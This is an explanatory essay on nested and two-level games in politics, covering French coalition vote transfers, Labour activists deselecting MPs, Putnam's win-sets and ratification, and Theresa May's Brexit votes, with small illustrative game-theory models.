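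*Coordination and Bandwagon Effects* (Granzier, Pons and Tricaud, 2019) reports that the threshold for qualifying rose from 5% of voters in 1958 to 10% of registered voters in 1966 and 12.5% in 1976. At 80% turnout, 12.5% of registered voters is more than 15% of the votes. Candidates who qualify can withdraw.

In the 1970s, four large French parties formed two coalitions, with the Communists and Socialists on the Left and the Gaullists and the followers of President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing on the Right. Allies normally ran against each other in the first round, and the weaker one then stood down for the stronger. The seat could depend on what the weaker candidate's voters did in the second round.

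Suppose the Socialist gets 26% in the first round, the Communist 24%, the Gaullist 27% and the Giscardian 23%, so each coalition has half the vote. The Communist and the Giscardian then withdraw. If 95% of the Giscardian's voters support the Gaullist in the second round, while only 90% of the Communist's voters support the Socialist and the rest stay at home, the Gaullist wins by 48.85 to 47.6. A Communist voter who switches to the Gaullist shifts the margin toward the Gaullist by twice as much as one who stays at home.

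Tsebelis wanted to know why a party would let its own side lose like this. French allies have a week to reconcile, while rivals in an American primary have months before they face the other party. Even with that much time, Tsebelis notes, defeated primary candidates have sometimes refused to endorse the winner.

### What the local balance does to the payoffs

In Tsebelis's account, each French party plays three games at once. It deals with its ally nationally, competes against the opposing coalition in each constituency, and competes with its ally there too. The local balance of forces sets the allies' payoffs, which determine how likely they are to cooperate.

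A small model shows how this could work (the model and its numbers are an illustration). Each ally either cooperates, by going easy on the other in the first round and urging its voters to transfer in the second, or defects, by attacking the other or doing very little. An ally who defects alone gains an amount g at the other's expense, and the other loses g. One defection also makes the coalition less likely to win the seat, which costs each ally x. If the second ally defects as well, that costs each of them a further y, and the gains from rivalry cancel out. Counting from the payoff for mutual cooperation, this gives

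R = 0, T = g − x, S = −g − x, P = −(x + y).

The race between the coalitions determines x and y, which are close to zero if one coalition is certain to win the seat and grow as the race tightens. The balance between the allies determines g. When the allies are nearly level, a few hundred votes decide which of them reaches the second round and perhaps wins the seat, so attacking the ally is worth a lot, but it is worth little when one is far ahead.

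Let the seat be worth 10 to each ally if either of them wins it. The next table gives three kinds of constituency.

| Constituency | Chance of winning if neither defects | If one defects | If both defect | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98% | 97% | 96% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leaning | 90% | 80% | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Close | 50% | 15% | 5% | 3.5 | 1 |

When the allies are nearly level (g = 2), they play a prisoners' dilemma in the safe seat. In the leaning seat they play chicken, because the coalition can survive one defection but not two. In the close seat they play an assurance game, because a single defection ruins the coalition's chances.

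The allies also respond to each other. Let p again be the chance that the partner answers in kind. Cooperation then pays when

p > 2g / (2g + x + y).

| Constituency | p needed when the allies are level (g = 2) | p needed when one is far ahead (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Leaning | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Close | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Allies should therefore cooperate when the coalitions are close and one ally clearly leads the other, and cooperate least in safe seats where the two allies are evenly matched. The formula contains only the sum of x and y, so how the loss divides between the first defection and the second determines whether the allies are in chicken or assurance, but not how much they need to trust each other. This agrees with Tsebelis's own proof, which covers all three games.

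### The election of March 1978

Tsebelis tested the theory on the 1978 parliamentary election in the constituencies of metropolitan France. Polls had pointed to a victory for the Left, but the Communists and Socialists had fallen out the year before over revising their joint programme, and the Left lost.

Because ballots are secret, Tsebelis could not observe how individual voters moved between rounds. He instead used constituency totals, comparing the second-round vote for a coalition's remaining candidate with what its parties had won in the first. He then ran a regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes on average when one factor changes and the others stay the same. The factors were the relative size of the two coalitions, the relative size of the partners within each and, in one version, the identity of the opposing party. The results fitted the theory for every party.

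The theory predicts only how the same party's behaviour should differ between constituencies. Tsebelis warns that it cannot compare one party's loyalty with another's, because an extra seat may be worth much more to the Communists than to the Socialists. The equation is also a straight-line approximation. In the model above, the necessary trust falls quickly as a safe seat starts to become competitive and slowly after that, and a straight line would obscure this difference.

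The unexplained parts of the results may also be correlated. Tsebelis answers that this only makes the test more cautious, so any significant result would be even stronger with a better method. He is right if the correlation runs between equations for different parties. But if it runs between neighbouring constituencies, which share local newspapers, employers and feuds, the usual calculation tends to overstate how certain the results are.

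Working from totals creates a harder problem. Suppose that 10,000 people voted Communist in the first round and that the Socialist gains exactly 10,000 votes in the second. Every Communist voter may have switched to the Socialist, or 2,000 may have stayed at home while 2,000 people who had skipped the first round voted Socialist. The totals are the same, but the Communists' loyalty is 100% in the first case and 80% in the second. Inferring what individuals did from what groups did is called the ecological fallacy. Tsebelis concedes that constituency totals can't solve this problem, but thinks French politics was so polarised in 1978 that such hidden movements were small.

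Errors of this sort could create the results if they varied with the closeness of the race, while random errors would only blur them. If a tight contest brought out extra voters on both sides, the coalitions would look more loyal in tight contests even if no first-round voter behaved differently. Granzier and colleagues found that second-round turnout in their much larger set of French elections was not substantially higher where the first round had been close. This is some reassurance, although they measured closeness between individual candidates, not between coalitions.

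### Where voters can see the game

Tsebelis also found that parties behaved differently depending on whether the electorate could see the game they were playing. The idea of several arenas gives a good reason to expect this. If a party visibly undermines its ally, it faces consequences in the national alliance and among voters who wanted the coalition to win, but it can avoid them by acting quietly.

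Between the rounds, a beaten ally decides whether to withdraw its candidate, which everyone can see, and whether to have its local branches knock on doors for its partner, which hardly anyone can. Even if few of its voters transfer, the only sign is a disappointing total that could have several causes. Parties are therefore likely to keep their public promises and do less to keep the private ones. An observer who followed only party leaders' declarations would then overestimate the coalition's unity.

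### Ideological distance

The main rival explanation, based on voters' opinions, comes from *spatial models*, in which parties and voters have positions on a line from left to right and a voter whose party is out of the race supports the nearest one remaining. Tsebelis takes three predictions from this literature. Communist voters will vote Socialist in the second round, since every other choice is further to the right. Socialist voters will support a Communist less reliably, because some of them are about as close to the Right. The Right will transfer its votes better than the Left, because its two parties are closer together. The political scientist Stefano Bartolini called the imbalance between Communist and Socialist voters a "positional advantage" for the Socialists.

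The distance between parties is a sensible explanation of average vote transfers, but it is much the same everywhere, while every party transferred its votes well in some constituencies and badly in others. Communists sometimes let a Socialist lose to the Right, which we would not expect from any measure of distance. Explaining this variation requires a factor that changes from place to place, as the local balance does.

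A defender of the spatial approach could reply that voters also differ from place to place. Socialists in an industrial town with a Communist mayor may be further to the left than Socialists in a farming district, and the Communists will also be stronger in the town. The size of the parties would then partly reflect their voters' opinions. Comparing a party only with itself does not remove this difficulty, because its supporters differ from one constituency to the next.

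The two explanations are compatible. Distance could set a party's usual level of loyalty, and the local balance could raise or lower it. Tsebelis prefers the nested game because it applies the same rule to all four parties, while the spatial account needs a separate explanation for each. But the 1978 test doesn't compare parties, so it cannot show that distance is unimportant.

### Beyond a single election

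One election is a narrow basis for a general theory, especially one that includes a national arena. In 1978 the quarrel between the Communist and Socialist leaders was the same in every constituency, so the data could not show how much it mattered. In *No hard feelings?*, Willis and Indridason (2025) revisit Tsebelis's article using elections from 1958 to 2012, a period in which alliances formed, broke and formed again. They also place the decisive choice earlier, before the first round. The two-round system lets similar parties unite behind one candidate in the second round, but they compete in the first, and if one party attacks its neighbour before then, the neighbour's supporters may not help it in the second. Their added hypotheses concern when parties manage to hold back from such attacks, which in the model above is the choice of whether to take g.

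Granzier and colleagues study which candidates withdraw, the public half of the bargain. Their French sample covers 22,557 contests in 26 parliamentary and local elections between 1958 and 2017. They use a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares candidates who finished just ahead of a rival with candidates who finished just behind. When only a few votes separate two candidates, their order is close to random, so a jump in later outcomes must come from the ranking itself.

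| First-round ranking | Effect on staying in the race | Effect on winning the seat |
|---|---|---|
| First instead of second | +5.6 points | +5.8 points |
| Second instead of third | +23.5 points | +9.9 points |
| Third instead of fourth | +14.6 points | +2.2 points |

Coming first rather than second has a much larger effect when the two candidates belong to the same political camp, partly for strategic reasons. The effect is larger when a strong third candidate threatens the top two than when the third is far behind. This is consistent with allies uniting under outside pressure, and it supports the part of Tsebelis's theory about competition between coalitions.

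The first-round ranking also helps allies get past a problem in the theory. When two allies are evenly matched, they are playing chicken over who withdraws, and the temptation to fight is greatest. The game has two equilibria, and the allies can use the ranking to choose between them without negotiating, even when the difference in votes is too small to show who would be the better candidate.

Some of these withdrawals are harder to explain by the local payoffs. When only two candidates qualify and both are on the left, the Left wins the seat whatever happens, so x and y are zero, and g is at its maximum because the two are level. The runner-up should therefore stay in the race. Yet Granzier and colleagues find that these runners-up often withdraw, because left-wing parties have agreed to let their supporters' first-round choice decide the matter. The national arena can explain this, since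 a party that gives up a winnable seat in one constituency can expect its partner to do the same in another. Granzier and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that parties faced with a complicated bargain tend to fall back on a simple norm. Both explanations predict withdrawal.

Parties don't control their voters, either. According to the French research institute IPP (2019), when a third candidate stays in for the second round, the share of people who vote for any candidate rises by 7.8 points and the combined share of the top two falls by 6.9. Many people would evidently rather vote for a candidate they like than help choose between the two who can win. The institute advises similar parties to agree to field fewer candidates, which is the sort of cooperation Tsebelis was trying to explain. In *Parties and Voters' Coordination in the Second Round*, Laurent and Blais examined 156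 towns and cities where four lists had competed in the first round of the 2014 municipal elections, and they attribute the final vote of the top two to both parties and voters.

Granzier and colleagues find that finishing first in the first round added at least 1.3 points to a candidate's share in the second, even among candidates who both stayed in. They attribute much of this to a *bandwagon effect*, the pleasure of voting for the winner. A measure of transfers based on vote totals will therefore count some bandwagon votes as cohesion between allies.

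### Why Labour activists dropped their own MPs

In the 1970s and 1980s, local activists in the British Labour Party seemed to be throwing away seats. They chose the party's parliamentary candidate in each constituency, and some used this power against a sitting member of parliament (MP) they found too moderate.

In July 1975 the local Labour party in Newham North-East, in east London, rejected Reg Prentice, then a cabinet minister. Prentice joined the Conservatives, won a safe Conservative seat at the 1979 election and became a minister under Margaret Thatcher. The activists found Labour's next candidate too moderate as well, so that candidate gave up the nomination shortly before the election. Ron Leighton held Newham North-East for Labour in 1979, although Tsebelis writes that the party lost the seat as a result of these events. Labour did lose a minister, and his vote in parliament from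 1977 until the election.

Bermondsey, in south London, is a better example. In the book's account, which Hovi (1992) quotes in a review, Bob Mellish resigned the seat in March 1983 under pressure from local activists. Their leader, Peter Tatchell, became the Labour candidate, and a Liberal won by about nine thousand votes in one of Labour's safest seats in the London area. The book has the month wrong, since the by-election took place on 24 February 1983. The activists were not solely responsible for the size of the defeat, because Mellish supported a rival candidate and Tatchell faced a campaign full of homophobic abuse. But Labour started a fight in a seat it could hardly lose, lost the seat, and did not win the area back until 2015.

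Tsebelis explains such choices by starting with the simplest possible game and adding to it until the activists' behaviour makes sense.

In the one-shot game, a single MP first chooses whether to stay moderate or move left, and the activists then keep or replace the MP. As an illustration, suppose the activists value a term with a left-wing MP at 4, a term with a moderate at 3, and a term without the seat at 0. The MP gets 3 for staying moderate and keeping the seat, 2 for moving left and keeping it, and 0 for losing the nomination. The example assumes that a new candidate would certainly lose the election.

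Solving a game like this starts with the last move. Faced with a moderate MP, the activists get 3 by doing nothing and 0 by acting, so they do nothing. The MP can work this out and stays moderate. The activists' threats are therefore not credible, and no MP should ever lose a nomination. Because this game cannot produce what happened in Bermondsey, Tsebelis changes it.

Labour's party leadership, the National Executive Committee (NEC), could intervene in disputes between a local party and its MP. Adding it as a third player makes the game more realistic, but on its own makes the activists' behaviour harder to explain. The NEC wants to win seats, so it has good reason to protect a popular moderate, and activists who expect it to prevail have even less reason to start a dispute. Including the NEC helps explain their behaviour when the game is repeated, because the NEC can also learn that a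 fight with the activists will be long and unpleasant.

**Repeated elections.** Let L be the one-time loss from giving up the seat and g the gain at every later election from having an MP who has learnt the lesson. The later gains add up to gδ + gδ² + gδ³ and so on, so the loss is worth bearing if

L ≤ g × δ/(1 − δ).

In the illustration, L is 3 and g is 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the later gains are worth 4, which is more than L, so the activists should act. With 0.7, the gains are worth only about 2.3, so they should put up with the moderate. The threshold is 0.75. Because general elections come every four or five years, this means discounting the future by only about 6% a year, a demanding condition for volunteers who may move house or leave the party.

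Activists have to be more patient if Labour does not regain the seat at the next election. If Labour loses it for two elections instead of one, the discount factor has to be about 0.87. Labour lost Bermondsey for a generation, and no later gain within that constituency could have made up for it. The benefit would have had to come from frightening MPs elsewhere. But then one local party bears the whole loss while left-wing activists all over the country benefit, so each local party would prefer another to go first.

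If everyone knows the activists' payoffs and which election is the last, their threat to reject MPs unravels from the end, as cooperation does in a repeated prisoners' dilemma with a known last round. Tsebelis avoids this problem by assuming that the MPs and the NEC are unsure of the activists' payoffs. Activists who reject an MP then acquire a reputation for "toughness" that makes others more careful.

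In this illustration, the activists act as one movement. They face one MP now and five more at the next election, which is the last, and their discount factor is 0.8. There is a 10% chance that they are tough, meaning they would rather lose a seat than have a moderate hold it. Otherwise they are ordinary, with the payoffs above. The MPs know these odds but not which type the activists are.

At the last election, ordinary activists have no reputation left to protect, so they will keep a moderate MP. An MP who stays moderate therefore loses the nomination only if the activists are tough. Staying moderate is worth 3 to the MP if the activists are ordinary and 0 if they are tough, while moving left is worth 2 either way, so the MP will move left if the activists are more than one-third likely to be tough.

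The first MP is moderate. If ordinary activists keep this MP, they reveal that they are ordinary, and the other five MPs stay moderate. If they replace the MP, they lose 3 now but may later gain 1 from each of the other five, worth up to 4 in total today.

Ordinary activists can't replace a moderate every time, because a replacement would then carry no information. The five MPs would still put the chance that the activists are tough at 10%, and the sacrifice would be wasted. But if only tough activists ever replaced an MP, one replacement would convince everybody, and ordinary activists would always want to bluff. In equilibrium they bluff two times in nine. The total chance of a replacement is then 30%, with 10% from tough activists and 20% from ordinary ones, so after seeing one, the other MPs put the chance that the activists are tough at one third. Each moves left with a probability of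 three quarters, so a bluff gains ordinary activists 3 on average, the same as they lose by making it.

The first MP knows all this and still stays moderate, since a 70% chance of 3 is slightly better than a certain 2. So three times in ten the activists sacrifice the seat, and in two of those three cases they would have preferred to keep it.

The example also bears on a dispute about who held power in the Labour Party. Earlier researchers had tried to measure the strength of local parties against the leadership by counting how often such conflicts occurred and who won them. Tsebelis objects to this measure. In the illustration, no MP loses a nomination when the chance that activists are tough is zero, because the activists are harmless, or when it is 40%, because every MP moves left in advance. An observer who counted conflicts would see none in either case and could not tell powerless activists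 from very powerful ones.

**Competition between parties.** The example so far assumes that a new candidate is certain to lose, but the chance of losing depends on the other parties. Let ℓ be the chance that replacing the MP costs Labour the seat. If Labour holds it, the activists have a left-wing MP, worth 4, so replacing the MP is worth 4(1 − ℓ). Keeping a moderate is worth 3, so the loss from replacing the MP is 3 − 4(1 − ℓ), or 4ℓ − 1. With ℓ = 1 this gives the original loss of 3. With ℓ = ½ the loss is 1, and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to justify replacing the MP. If ℓ is below one quarter, replacing the MP is worth more than keeping a moderate, so the activists should do it even if they never expect to face another election.

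The game between MP and activists is nested in the contest with the Conservatives, in the constituency and nationally, because that contest determines how much harm a local quarrel does. Conflicts should therefore be concentrated in safe Labour seats and rare in marginal ones. This can be tested, since previous election results measure how safe a seat is independently of what the activists did. Newham and Bermondsey were both safe seats, but two famous cases chosen for their drama are not enough to test the prediction.

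### Hovi's objection

Tsebelis uses mathematics to analyse the single game between MP and activists, but discusses repeated games with uncertainty in words. Hovi admires the book, especially the way it begins with the simplest case, but finds this switch puzzling because more complicated models have a greater need for mathematics. Mathematics might have let Tsebelis state exactly when a given set of strategies is an equilibrium, and he could have put the technical parts in an appendix, as he does elsewhere in the book.

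Hovi doubts that the main conclusions would have changed, but they might have become much more conditional. In the illustration above, the first MP risks staying moderate only if the chance that the activists are tough is below one in nine. Above that, the MP gives in and avoids an outcome like Bermondsey. Deselection in this example requires that the MPs think the activists are probably bluffing and that the activists are willing to bluff. A verbal argument that reputation is valuable does not show how specific these conditions are.

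Repeated games also tend to have many equilibria. An equilibrium in which the activists punish a moderate as a warning to others usually exists alongside one in which they never do, so showing that their behaviour could be rational does not fully explain it. Activists who would rather lose an election than be represented by a moderate would have behaved the same way as activists who were building a reputation. Telling them apart would require evidence of what they expected at the time, perhaps from the minutes of their meetings.

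Elsewhere in the same review, Hovi gives a reason to think that calculation may have played a smaller part. Incentive-based models do well where incentives are strong, as with paying taxes, and badly where they are weak, as with voting or joining an association for a small fee. When incentives are weak, principles and social norms easily outweigh calculation. Hovi does not apply this to Labour, but a local activist was an unpaid member with one vote on a committee and had very little to gain personally from frightening an MP in another city.

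## How another arena limits what can be agreed

French parties could always undermine an ally, and Labour activists could always drop their MP. The other arenas only changed what these choices were worth to them. Another arena can also take a choice away. An American president and a foreign government may both want a treaty, but the United States can't ratify it unless two thirds of the senators voting approve. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it.

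The American political scientist Robert Putnam built a theory around this kind of link in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988), published the same year as Tsebelis's article on French coalitions. He describes international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A national leader bargains with foreign leaders at one table and with domestic parties, ministries and interest groups at another, and any deal has to be acceptable at both. Putnam mentions Tsebelis's nested games in a footnote, among several similar models, and leaves the comparison for later.

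### Two tables

Putnam starts from the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and Jimmy Carter promised to remove controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept almost all of these promises. In each country, a powerful minority inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public but, by Putnam's account, privately welcomed the push.

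Putnam splits such a negotiation into two stages. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement (Level I), and each side's constituents then decide whether to ratify it (Level II). Ratification means any domestic decision the agreement requires, even if there is no vote. For example, it fails if a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but the unions refuse to cooperate. Both sides must ratify the same text, so constituents can only accept or reject it, and any amendment reopens the talks.

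The *win-set* is the set of all agreements that the constituents at home would ratify. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

Suppose an agreement is a number from 0 to 100. Country A wants it high and country B wants it low. A's parliament will ratify 40 or more, and B's will ratify 60 or less.

| A's parliament demands at least | Agreements both sides can ratify | Worst possible deal for A |
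|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| 55 | 55 to 60 | 55 |
| 65 | none | no deal |

A stricter parliament helps A until the demand passes 60, when no overlap remains and the benefit abruptly disappears. Putnam makes the same point and cites the Falkland Islands as a case where win-sets didn't overlap. Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements before the 1982 war, but one side or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

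A player who defects in a prisoners' dilemma breaks a promise because they gain by breaking it. Putnam calls this *voluntary defection*. In what he calls *involuntary defection*, the negotiator wants to keep the promise but is blocked at home. In the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a rule that raised duties on certain imports, but Congress refused to carry this out. The threat of future punishment, which supports cooperation in an iterated game, does little to prevent involuntary defection, because the negotiator already wants to keep the promise. Other governments may also struggle to tell the two kinds of defection apart, since a negotiator who has changed their mind can blame the parliament.

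### What widens or narrows a win-set

Constituents compare an agreement with having no agreement, so a deal they dislike can still pass if the alternative is worse. The less they would suffer without a deal, the smaller the win-set. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements than small trading countries and to drive harder bargains when they do.

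The kind of disagreement at home also affects what can be agreed. On some issues everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how much to risk for it. For example, nobody in Washington complained that the Panama Canal treaty took too much from Panama. On such issues a better deal abroad always brings more votes at home, and the hawks make agreement harder. On other issues constituents want opposite things, and Putnam shows that this can make agreement easier. The table gives his example, in which voters rank two possible agreements, A and B, against no agreement.

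| Ranking | Divided country | United country |
|---|---|---|
| A, then no agreement, then B | 45% | 90% |
| B, then no agreement, then A | 45% | 0% |
| B, then A, then no agreement | 10% | 10% |

In the divided country, 55% would ratify A and 55% would ratify B, so the negotiator can agree to either one. In the united country, everyone would ratify A but only 10% would ratify B. If the foreign government can accept only B, only the divided country can make a deal.

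Publicity tends to shrink the win-set because it draws in people who worry less about talks breaking down. The Belgian leaders who negotiated the Egmont Pact in secret faced this problem when they took it back to their own supporters.

Ratification rules set the number of votes a deal needs. König and Slapin (2004), who study parliaments' influence on European Union treaties, contrast Britain, where a simple majority is enough, with Germany, where a treaty may need two thirds of both chambers. Party discipline makes a high threshold easier to meet, so a leader whose members vote as they are told can ratify more deals.

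Negotiators also try to move the boundaries of the win-set. Carter's staff offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal treaty through. By Putnam's reasoning, a foreign government should also target its concessions at swing voters, even if another concession would be worth more to their country as a whole. Ideally, a negotiator wants the other side to believe that the proposed deal will certainly pass and that one slightly better for them would certainly fail. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent a senator to persuade Schmidt that ending oil price controls immediately was politically impossible, but that ending them by 1981 could be done.

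A deal inside both win-sets can still fail if a negotiator opposes it. Putnam cites evidence that about 80% of American senators and of the public in 1919 would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with reservations, and that Britain and France could have tolerated the reservations. President Woodrow Wilson refused them, and the Senate never ratified the treaty.

International bargaining can add options as well as remove them. A majority of Americans might oppose higher oil prices and yet accept them in return for export jobs. No one in Washington could offer that exchange without other countries, because the jobs depended on growth in Germany and Japan.

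### Do tied hands help?

The top two rows of the 0-to-100 example suggest that a negotiator gains from a strict parliament. Later writers call this claim the *Schelling conjecture*, after Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote in 1960 that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". When Congress has fixed the American position by law and will not meet again in time to change it, the other side can see that pressing for more is useless. Schelling added that the tactic may commit a negotiator to a position that the other side can't accept. Putnam points out that, oddly, the same reasoning implies that a secure dictator should get worse terms than a democratic leader with a troublesome parliament, because nobody believes a dictator who says that the people won't allow a concession.

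Whether a leader should want tied hands depends on what the leader knows about the other side. In the two-country example, suppose A's leader would be content with anything above 40, and B's negotiator always offers the lowest number that A can ratify. A's leader knows only that B's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 70.

| A's parliament demands | Chance of a deal | A's gain above 40 if there is a deal | Average gain |
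|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 55 | 75% | 15 | 11.25 |
| 60 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 65 | 25% | 25 | 6.25 |

A's leader does best with a parliament that demands 55, even though this brings a one in four chance of getting nothing. So a breakdown doesn't prove that anyone miscalculated. A leader who could choose a parliament would therefore choose a moderately strict one, but leaders usually can't.

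In several formal models, a domestic constraint helps a negotiator only up to a point. In Milner and Rosendorff's *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (1997), a president can use a hawkish legislature to get concessions from a foreign country only if the legislature isn't too hawkish. Elections weaken the tactic further because the president can no longer predict exactly what the legislature will accept. Under that uncertainty, greater division between the president and the legislature makes failure more likely and reduces the president's influence abroad.

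Most early models placed a domestic constraint on only one side, but Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, places one on both. A negotiator with a tight constraint still gains against one whose constraint is loose or moderate. But when the two sides lack information about each other, this result can reverse, and in one equilibrium they delay so long that both end up worse off than if neither had been constrained.

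Ratification depends even more on what negotiators know about their own side. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, finds that ratification is not difficult when only the foreigners are uncertain about what parliament will accept, because a negotiator who knows brings home only an agreement that can pass. Ratification can fail when the negotiator is uncertain too, although a constrained negotiator may still do better on average than an unconstrained one. According to Milner and Rosendorff (1996), in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, lobbies that inform Congress about a treaty make cooperation more likely.

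These models usually assume that the parliament approves anything better than no deal, so it has no influence when every likely deal is better than none. Humphreys argues in *Strategic Ratification* that this underestimates parliaments, because they can often reject a deal and wait for another.

In Humphreys's model, two negotiators take turns proposing a deal, everyone loses something from delay, and a ratifier on one side must approve. Suppose they are dividing a dollar, and the first negotiator has a discount factor of 0.9 while the second, who is less patient, has 0.8. With no ratifier, the first negotiator can settle by offering the second about 29 cents. If the second negotiator has a ratifier who receives a tiny part of that side's share and is very patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, the first negotiator must offer about 66 cents. (The discount factors are illustrative, and the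 formulas are Humphreys's.) That side's share more than doubles, although the ratifier would rather have any deal than none. The increase comes from the ratifier's patience, since the first negotiator is in effect bargaining with the ratifier.

Whether a ratifier helps their own negotiator depends on what the ratifier cares about. A ratifier with an extreme position on the disputed issue helps. A ratifier who disagrees with their own negotiator on an issue where the two negotiators agree hurts, because the other side can win the ratifier's approval with a concession that the ratifier's negotiator does not value. A ratifier can also leave both negotiators worse off. In one of Humphreys's examples, their payoffs are 9 and 10 without a ratifier, and 8.3 and 9.7 with one.

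Humphreys limits these results to cases where a failure to agree also hurts the ratifiers. When some ratifiers like the status quo, the win-set matters again, and having tied hands can help a negotiator, hurt them or make no difference.

Sethi and Yoo find in *Group bargaining* that when two groups divide a fixed sum, a group receives more if it requires a larger majority to ratify an agreement. The group's size does not affect how much it receives. A higher threshold also makes the division within the group more equal.

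Formal ratification is rare, so *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) treats the next election as the constraint on leaders. A leader then has to please voters who are choosing between candidates, rather than get one text past a parliament. In the paper's model, hawks can end up with worse deals.

### What negotiators have gained from it

The historical evidence is mixed and consists mostly of case studies. Putnam quotes a British diplomat on the 1954 talks over Trieste, a port that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed. The weak Italian government warned two or three times that it would lose the election without a concession, and the diplomat recalled that this "almost always took a trick". During the Panama Canal talks, Carter and the secretary of state kept reminding the Panamanians that 67 senators had to agree. But negotiators have good reason to make this argument whether or not it works,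 and their memories of which arguments worked are weak evidence.

Putnam, Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson later edited *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a volume of case studies designed to test the theory. Evans concluded that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands and usually gained little when they did. Leaders generally prefer to keep room for manoeuvre, since they still have to deal with their supporters after the talks end.

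The European Union offers a more systematic test, because many governments with different ratification rules negotiate the same treaty. Hug and Koenig (2002) study the conference that produced the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. The member states dropped about half of the issues in the draft to reach a consensus, and the governments' preferences explain the final treaty better when combined with ratification constraints than they do alone. Domestic arenas therefore limited what the governments could agree on, as Putnam's theory predicts. This is a weaker claim than Schelling's, because a government can keep an unwelcome clause out of a treaty without winning anything in exchange.

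### Theresa May's three votes

Putnam's basic model gives each negotiator one opponent abroad and one constituency at home. *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy*, by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, had already taken a wider view in 1985, describing three ways in which games in world politics connect. One issue can affect another, domestic politics can affect diplomacy, and a game with one set of players can be incompatible with a game against a different set. In the last case, a promise that secures one partner may drive away another.

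Theresa May faced this problem as Britain's prime minister. In March 2017 she began the formal process of leaving the European Union, and Article 50 of the EU treaty allowed two years to negotiate. She had already ruled out staying in the single market or the customs union, and had said that no deal was better than a bad one. In June 2017 she lost her majority in an early election and then depended on the ten MPs of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which wanted no new barriers between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom. The EU, which includes Ireland, insisted on no hard border between Northern Ireland and the Republic. Conservative hard Brexiters wanted Britain free of EU customs rules. These three demands are very hard to satisfy together.

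The withdrawal agreement of November 2018 contained a "backstop", which would keep the whole United Kingdom in a customs arrangement with the EU until the two sides found another way to keep the Irish border open. Two Brexit secretaries and the foreign secretary had resigned over May's plans by the time the text reached the Commons. The DUP voted against it every time. The right-hand column shows the result if all the Conservatives who voted against the deal had voted for it and no other votes had changed.

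| Vote in 2019 | For | Against | Defeat | Conservatives against | Result if they had voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 202 | 432 | 230 | 118 | passes by 6 |
| 12 March | 242 | 391 | 149 | 75 | passes by 1 |
| 29 March | 286 | 344 | 58 | 34 | passes by 10 |

The January defeat was the largest a British government had suffered in the modern Commons. But May's own party could have passed the deal each time, even without the DUP. She lacked party discipline, which Putnam lists among the things that widen a win-set.

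Scholarship on Brexit often uses this framework. Pauline Schnapper's chapter in Routledge's collection *The Nested Games of Brexit* treats May's negotiations as a two-level game. Tufts' *Sympathy for May?* describes the domestic side as two simultaneous games of chicken, one against the hard Brexiters and one against the MPs who wanted to remain. May tried to convince each group that its favourite outcome was becoming less likely, so that it would settle for her deal as its second choice.

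Another small illustrative model shows why this was so difficult. In it, hard Brexiters value leaving without a deal at 10, May's deal at 6 and staying in the EU at 0. Remainers value staying at 10, the deal at 6 and no deal at 0. Each group votes the deal down if it puts the chance of its favourite outcome above 60%. If the two groups agree about the odds, they can't both do this, because the two chances add up to at most 100%. Both will reject the deal only if each side believes that delay is working in its favour, or if they dislike the deal more than these numbers suggest. If the deal is worth only 4 to both groups, they will both reject it whenever the chance of each group's favourite outcome is between 40% and 60%, without either being mistaken.

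May therefore had to frighten the Remainers with the prospect of no deal and the Brexiters with the prospect of no Brexit, and both groups heard everything she said. On 13 March the Commons voted against leaving without a deal, and the next day it voted to seek a delay. These votes gave the Brexiters more reason to fear losing Brexit, and the number of Conservative rebels fell from 75 to 34. The votes also gave the Remainers less reason to fear no deal, and most opposition MPs still opposed May's deal. This fits the model, but May had also promised Conservative MPs that she would resign if the deal passed, and that promise may have changed as many votes.

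Brexit is also a hard case for the Schelling conjecture. May's constraint was plainly visible after a defeat by 230 votes, yet the EU offered only legal assurances about the backstop and refused to reopen the agreement. Before the talks began, Hancké (2016), in *Brexit, red lines and the EU*, had predicted that announcing "red lines" would achieve little, partly because the rules of Article 50 favoured the EU. Britain would be out after two years with or without a deal, and a breakdown would hurt it more than most other members. The EU was constrained too, since the agreement needed the approval of at least 20 of the other 27 governments and the European Parliament. In Tarar's model, a side gains an advantage only if its constraint is clearly tighter than the other's.

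The EU did reopen the agreement for May's successor, Boris Johnson, in October 2019. But the new text replaced the backstop with special arrangements for Northern Ireland alone, close to what the EU had proposed in early 2018. Johnson got a deal by giving up the DUP's support. Parliament passed it only after the December election gave the Conservatives a majority of 80, so the decisive change was in who voted on ratification.

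Martill argues in *Prisoners of their own device* that Britain's negotiating tactics were part of the problem. David Cameron, who had renegotiated Britain's terms of membership before the 2016 referendum, and then May tried to use Eurosceptic feeling at home to make it credible that Britain would walk away. This helped to harden the opinions that later constrained them. Putnam had warned that rallying supporters is an effective way to look committed abroad, but can change their minds permanently, and they may then reject the compromise that the rally was supposed to secure. In the illustration, a leader who persuades parliament to demand 65 as a bluff may find that parliament will not accept less.

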